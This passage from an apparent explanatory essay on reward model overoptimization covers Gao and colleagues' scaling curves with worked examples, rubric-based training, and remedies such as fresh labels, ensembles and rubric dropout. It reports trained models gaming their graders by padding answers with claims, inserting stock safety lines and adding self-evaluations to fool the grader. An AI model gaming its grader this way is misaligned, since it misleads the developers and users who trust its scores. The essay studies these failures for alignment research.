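The proven limits are much weaker than these results. If every model of the agent starts out equally likely, the theorem would allow the imitator to ask about more than 10⁵⁰ decisions in a row. For a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the agent, the limit on its probability under the imitator is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Cohen and colleagues call their limits' dependence on the correct model's prior probability disappointing.

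The method also has practical drawbacks. The person has to remain available, though less and less often. One model on the list must describe her exactly, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. Developers must also estimate that model's prior probability to choose α.

### Why the highest score misleads

An imitator's mistakes may fall anywhere, but training for approval pushes a model towards mistakes that raise its score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score a model judge gives as

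score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias includes tendencies such as favouring long or flattering answers. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the bias term instead of true quality.

Noise alone makes high scores overstate quality. Suppose quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and there is no bias. A draft that scores three points above average can then be expected to be only 1.5 points better than average, because noise accounts for half the variation in scores. Higher-scoring drafts are still better on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that this kind of noise can't explain why quality eventually falls as the score rises.

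Their main explanation is that the training itself causes distribution shift. If longer articles were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good. A model trained for approval then writes articles far longer than any in the data. At some point the extra length stops helping, but the score keeps rising.

### How quality rises and falls

To measure this without a huge number of human labels, Gao and his co-authors used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" judge and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers in two ways. *Best-of-n* selection samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language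 model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

They measured how far each method moved the language model from its starting point with the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, π(y) is the new probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. They defined the distance d as √KL. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

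The true judge's average score R, measured from where it started, followed two curves:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this α is unrelated to the one in conservative imitation. Quality rises faster at first when α is larger, and it starts to fall sooner when β is larger.

The best-of-n curve expands to αd − βd², which has a slope of α − 2βd. The slope is zero at d = α/(2β), where quality peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, quality peaks at a distance of 2:

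| Answers sampled (n) | Distance (d) | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four. The reward model's own score keeps rising, so the problem can't be detected from that score. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

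Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the reward models predicted the true judge's choices hardly better than chance, and training on the same data four times did not help. This is a concern for anyone with only a few expert answers, although these models began from GPT-3, and later ones start with more knowledge.

Aouad and colleagues give a rough rule for when to stop. Increasing the KL divergence beyond ln(1 + 2pM) can't raise their limit on improvement, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant. If p is again 1%, best-of-n selection reaches that point at about 7 answers for 100 comparisons, 56 for 1,000 and 545 for 10,000. A good pretrained judge may allow more answers.

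Some methods skip the reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of answers, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted their results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

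### When the "true" judge is wrong

Gao and colleagues' experiment could not test whether the true judge's scores were right, as one of their examples shows. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The reward model's top choice among ten answers was "A sponge". Its top choice among 100 described a tornado, and the true judge gave it a low score. Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole, and the true judge scored it above the sponge.

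The experiment counts the pothole as a good answer, though most people would not. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out the difference between what labels reward and what people want, for instance when labellers choose an answer that only looks right. Slow judgments are meant to reduce this difference, so the experiment can't show how much they would help.

The true judge also never contradicted itself, unlike a person. Aouad and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding enough noise to change about a third of the labels, and the best achievable quality still grew in much the same way with more comparisons. But their true judge was also a model, so its systematic mistakes counted as correct. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

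### Exploiting rubrics and model graders

Recent experiments have found similar problems when a language model grades answers against a written rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case, studied by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a grader using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while graders without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

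About 90% of the rubric points rewarded answers for including something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%, but they did worse on criteria about what to leave out. The model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, which met more criteria even if some of the other claims were wrong. A stock line telling the reader to see a doctor could also earn safety points. Both sets of graders were AI models, so their disagreement alone doesn't prove that the original answers were better, but the change in what the model wrote fits reward hacking.

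Models can also target the grader itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. The researchers responded by adding criteria against such tricks. These criteria help only with tricks that someone has already noticed.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked models as they trained on medical and science rubrics, and used a stronger grader to check their answers. The models learned to satisfy the training grader without writing better answers. The proposed remedy is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a model can't keep optimising for the same list. All answers to a question are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their scores stay comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. But removing criteria can't make up for one the rubric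 lacks, for example if the physician who wrote it never thought to penalise a false claim about meningitis.

*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, and could be combined with dropout.

### Other remedies

**Fresh human labels.** Developers can stop after a short distance, collect labels on the new answers, train a new reward model and continue. With k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve gives

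R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Compared with one long round, this adds βd ln k. With β = 0.25, a distance d of 4 and k = 4 rounds, the extra gain is about 1.4. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not measure it, and they assumed that α and β stay the same in every round. Both depend on the amount of data, so dividing a fixed supply of expert labels among four rounds would probably gain less. In an experiment by Ye and Benton, a story-writing model did far better when they kept updating the grader, though an AI model played the expert.

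Developers can train an ensemble of several reward models and use the average or the lowest of their scores. If three models score a draft 9, 4 and 3, using the lowest score prevents a mistaken 9 from making the draft look excellent. Using the lowest score fails if all three models make the same mistake, as they may if they learned from the same labels. Aouad and colleagues cite work concluding that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

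A common way to limit optimisation against a reward model is to subtract a penalty from the score, with the penalty growing as the trained model's KL divergence from its starting point increases. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve quality at any given divergence. Deciding when to stop requires some expert answers that the reward model was not trained on.

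Wu and colleagues' judge became more accurate on benchmarks when it reasoned before answering. Those benchmarks contain fixed pairs of answers, so they don't test whether a model trained to find the judge's weaknesses could fool it. A judge that checks facts should be harder to fool with confident claims, but a model could learn to write answers that mislead the judge's reasoning.

### What each approach gives up

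A model that copies the judge gives up most of its chance to do better than her. It can still remove noise, work faster and learn from a judge who has help, but it isn't trained to find solutions that she would recognise and never produce. However, nothing in its training rewards it for misleading her. Copying is safest when the model has the same abilities and information as the judge. Otherwise, a close match may be useless, as with the block-stacking robot, or dishonest, as with the missing phone call.

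Training a model to seek the judge's approval gives up that protection to make the model more capable. This approach is most attractive when work is much easier to check than to do and new labels are affordable. It is least attractive when the judge can miss a serious error, because training may then make that error more common.

A developer can combine the two approaches by sampling n answers from a copy and letting a learned judge choose the best. Any answer then appears at most n times as often as it would from the copy alone. With n = 16, an answer the copy would give once in a million attempts appears at most 16 times in a million. In the worked example, choosing from 16 answers achieves 90% of the greatest possible gain in quality, and reaching the rest would take about nine times as many. The limit offers little protection against common mistakes, though. If the copy gives a harmful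 answer once in 100 attempts and the judge ranks it highest, choosing the best of 16 produces that answer about 15% of the time.
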